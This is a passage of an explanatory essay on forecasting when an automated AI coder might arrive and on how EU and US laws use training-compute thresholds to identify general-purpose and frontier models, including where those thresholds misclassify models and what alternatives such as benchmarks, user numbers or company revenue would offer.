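Kokotajlo estimates that the present speed-up is 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires a speed-up of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. Raising the required speed-up to 32 adds less than four months. The present speed-up matters more, since starting from 1.2 would delay the automated coder by about a year. A METR study found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought those figures too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4.

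For the revenue anchor, the group relates the leading AI company's annual revenue to ability and guesses how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easier to measure than coding speed-up, but it also depends on prices and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He chose the parameters for each method himself, which makes the agreement weaker evidence, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced such choices. All of its forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. The group now shows the Epoch index by default instead of effective compute, partly because the idea that a single figure for training compute determines ability seems "increasingly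 fraught".

### Missing figures for the newest models

As of October 2026, no public estimate of training compute appeared to exist for any closed frontier model released that year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a database of more than 3,700 models, which was updated on 24 November and may now include some such estimates. Estimates exist for open models such as Kimi K2.5, but open models tend to trail the frontier. One AI Futures forecaster also notes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the data series behind the group's model date from the previous December.

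Forecasters can still estimate a company's total compute from its spending, as Whitfill and colleagues did for OpenAI. They can use that total to project how fast compute will grow, but not to work out how much went into any one model. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can check whether an older conversion from compute to ability accurately predicts how capable the latest models are.

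## How laws use compute to identify general and high-risk models

Regulators have an advantage over outside forecasters, because a law can require developers to calculate and report their training compute. The European Union uses two thresholds. The European Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most capable in existence and therefore poses "systemic risk". In the United States, lawmakers have mostly used a single threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to identify frontier models.

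### The European test for generality

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A developer can't easily tell from this definition whether a particular model qualifies. The European Commission wrote in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that a precise list of abilities was not feasible, and it set a training compute threshold instead. A model is probably general-purpose if "its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language", as text or speech. A model above this threshold that generates images or video from text also meets the criterion.

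The figure comes from a recital in the Act, which treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated that eight widely used models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. It had first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but raised it after deciding that some of its original example models, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

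Parameter count and training compute can rank models differently, even among those eight. One has 600 million parameters, fewer than the billion the recital mentions, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which puts it above the compute threshold at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which puts it below the threshold at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

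The Commission also gives hypothetical examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| What the model does | Meets the criterion | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of writing | yes | probably |
| Transcribes speech | yes | no |
| Reads text aloud | yes | no |
| Enlarges images | yes | no |
| Fills in missing parts of images | yes | no |
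| Generates music with lyrics | yes | no |
| Generates sound effects and some poor speech | yes | no |
| Plays chess or video games | no | no |
| Models the weather or physical systems | no | no |

Six of the eight narrow models meet the test for a general-purpose model and are excluded only by an exception for models that lack significant generality. The Commission seems to stretch its criterion in the image examples, since enlarging a picture does not require turning text into an image. Conversely, a model below the compute threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

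The output requirement excludes the chess program, which a compute threshold alone would not do. But neither part of the test measures breadth directly, so someone still has to look at what the model can do. Misclassifying a model at this level has fairly minor consequences, because the basic duties are mostly to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. But many models are affected. When the guidelines appeared, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

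Compute also determines when someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Epoch's estimate is right, the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Another company could therefore change a model's abilities as much as OpenAI did and stay far below the threshold.

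### The presumption of systemic risk

Under *Article 51* of the Act, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Because developers allocate compute in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins.

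Developers count compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10²³ test, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ test, it must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate synthetic text that is not public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models or of teacher models used in distillation. The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are within 30 per cent of the true figure.

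Developers can contest the presumption, but they must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts based on scaling laws. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, since in its view the model still poses risks that someone must manage. A developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if it judges that the model matches leading models in ability or impact. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

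The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and has been under pressure to do so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months.

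Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 did not change Article 51, as the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and the Commission does not appear to have changed its compute threshold separately since then. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August. On 29 August, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

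### The American threshold

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers had to notify the government, report how they protected the model's parameters, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

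SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations the developer uses for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that this version adopts California's definition of the models covered. It still uses compute to define a frontier model, but uses revenue to decide which developers count as large and have additional duties. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) gives the revenue threshold as $500 million and says the law takes effect on 1 January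 2027.

### Models on the wrong side of the line

A compute threshold can apply to a model that is no longer especially capable, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Its training compute is nearly four times the European threshold for systemic risk. At its release in July 2024, it was close enough to the frontier that presuming systemic risk was reasonable. Five months later, Microsoft's phi-4 scored higher on graduate-level science questions with about a fiftieth of the compute. Developers of models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, by which time Llama 3.1 405B will be three years old. Meta could argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models, and would probably have a strong case.

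The European threshold can also miss a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over half the threshold, yet it scored within two points of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The total counted under the law might be higher, since Epoch leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic text. But that compute would have to add 72 per cent to Epoch's estimate to reach the threshold, and even for phi-4 it added only about a quarter.

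GPT-5 was one of the most capable models of August 2025, but it may fall below the compute threshold that California and New York use to define a frontier model. Epoch's speculative estimate of its training compute is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI could still be a frontier developer. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the term covers anyone who has trained a frontier model, and GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, probably was one. But if Epoch's estimate is right, duties that apply only to frontier models would not cover GPT-5.

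The European procedures are more likely to correct the compute threshold's error when it includes a weak model than when it misses a capable one. The developer of a weak model above the threshold has to notify the Commission anyway and has good reason to object. If a capable model falls below the threshold, its developer has no reason to draw attention to it, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to find it. Designation is therefore likely to come later than notification would have, possibly after people are already using the model.

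### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute cheaply and in advance. Compute is also difficult to disguise, because a company that rents out chips can check how much a customer has used without seeing its code or data. A developer that uses less compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold spares small developers the cost of complying.

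They want regulators to use thresholds to identify models that may be risky, and to make the developers of those models investigate the risks properly. The protective measures a model needs should then depend on the results of evaluations. A regulator could require some precautions for every model above the threshold, provided the regulator can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

Hooker argues that fixed compute thresholds are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. She prefers thresholds that adjust as new models come out, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler agree that she raises relevant problems, but think she misjudges what thresholds are for and misrepresents some of the laws that use them.

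Using compute as a first filter makes false alarms tolerable, but it doesn't make missed models any less serious. If a threshold only starts an investigation, catching Llama 3.1 405B leads to some unnecessary work, and evaluators can then conclude that the model needs no special measures. But if the threshold misses Kimi K2.5, no investigation starts that could correct the error. Crossing the European threshold also does more than start an investigation, because it brings the full set of duties unless the developer successfully contests the presumption.

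In a joint essay for Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Somala, Ho and Krier give three reasons such omissions may become more common: reasoning training adds more ability per FLOP than pre-training, laws leave out the compute used for teacher and reward models, and tools and longer reasoning add ability after the developer has finished counting compute.

If better pre-training methods were the only problem, governments could update the compute threshold from time to time. The essay argues that such updates are probably not enough, because the stages of training are changing and nobody knows how they interact. It still argues that compute can help regulators choose which models to examine, partly because new abilities will probably continue to appear first among the developers that spend the most on compute. Google DeepMind has an interest in the outcome, since the thresholds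 apply to its own models, but the essay's technical objections agree with the independent evidence on post-training.

### Raising or lowering the line

Training methods improve every year, so a given ability takes less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, and as computing gets cheaper, more small developers will cross it. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks and accidents.

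Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what it is meant to identify. Suppose 10²⁵ FLOP was the right threshold in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. If the aim is to catch every model with a fixed level of ability, and better methods cut the compute needed to reach that level to a third each year, the threshold should have fallen 27-fold by March 2026, to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If the aim is to catch models near the frontier, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, it should have risen 64-fold, to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second threshold would then be about 1,700 times the first.

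The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission confirms that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level, and expects the standard to rise as models improve, which supports raising the compute threshold. But a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, doesn't become less dangerous when better models appear. A regulator worried about that ability needs a threshold that falls as developers learn to produce it with less compute.

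Raising the threshold in step with the largest training runs would have worked badly even for frontier models. By August 2025 the threshold would have reached about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four times Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. The table applies three possible thresholds to six models for which Epoch has published both compute estimates and index values. A model counts as strong if its index value is at least 145, an arbitrary cut-off.

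| Line (FLOP) | Strong models caught | Strong models missed | Weaker models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Grok 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 | none | GPT-4, gpt-oss-120b |
| 10²⁵ | Grok 4, GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 | none |

Six models are far too few to estimate error rates, but none of the three thresholds separates the strong models from the weaker ones. A threshold of 10²⁴ would also include ordinary models such as Llama 3.1 70B, and a regulator would have many more notifications to handle. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it can't correct for the differences in efficiency that cause both.

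### Counting more compute

Regulators could also count more of the compute that goes into a model. The European count already includes compute used to generate synthetic text, which the Biden order left out. Adding the compute used for reward models would be a modest extension.

Counting the compute used to train teacher models would have a larger effect, and would make it harder to stay under the threshold by distilling a larger model. But a small model for phones could then exceed 10²⁵ FLOP merely because it learned from a very large teacher, even if it was much weaker than the teacher. The threshold would cover some capable models that it now misses, along with many weak ones.

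Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training compute has weakened as developers have used more compute for reinforcement learning. But developers still fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so its total training compute is never final, and the Commission asks them to keep monitoring it after the first estimate.

Effective compute, which adjusts for better methods, would in principle be a more accurate measure than any raw total of training compute. Heim and Koessler rank it among the better indicators of risk but consider it much harder to measure. Estimates of how much frontier methods improve each year range at least from threefold to sixfold. After three years, two experts' estimates of a model's effective compute could therefore differ by a factor of eight, and they could disagree about whether it had crossed a legal threshold.

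### Adding tests and user numbers

Kimi K2.5 does well on ordinary benchmarks, so capability tests would have identified it. The European Commission has written that it may in future consider benchmarks when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability evaluations to find the most capable models, or with the number of users to find the most widely used ones.

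Benchmark scores and user numbers can't replace compute as an early warning, because scores exist only after training has produced a model and user numbers only after its release. Developers now prepare models to do well on benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are. A legal threshold based on scores would give developers that wanted to avoid regulation a reason to lower their scores instead, by leaving test-like questions out of the training data or running the test with a poor harness. Regulators would need private questions and their own evaluators, which would cost much more than estimating compute from the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

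User numbers measure a model's reach, not its ability. An old model built into a popular product could reach far more people than a new model with dangerous abilities. That reach is a good reason to regulate the old model's reliability and fairness, but user numbers would not help a regulator identify the dangerous model.

### Regulating companies by size

A regulator could also examine companies instead of measuring the compute used for each model. Somala, Ho and Krier suggest this as one option, along with rules for particular uses of AI. It suits how large developers work, since they share experiments, teacher models and synthetic data across many models. It could also cover models that a company uses only internally.

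Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's revenue test as narrowing the group of developers with additional obligations. Revenue is easy to audit, and a large company can better afford safety staff and outside evaluations than a start-up can. But revenue reflects past sales, and a new company with rich investors could train a very capable model before selling anything. An established company might also earn $500 million from products that have little to do with its AI.

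In New York, too, a large frontier developer must have both trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned enough revenue. Adding a condition can spare small companies unnecessary duties, but it can't bring in a capable model that the compute threshold missed. By Epoch's estimate, Kimi K2.5 used too little training compute to make its developer a frontier developer in New York, whatever the company's revenue. The European Commission can also designate models that don't meet the compute test, so it could cover Kimi K2.5 without lowering the threshold for everyone else.
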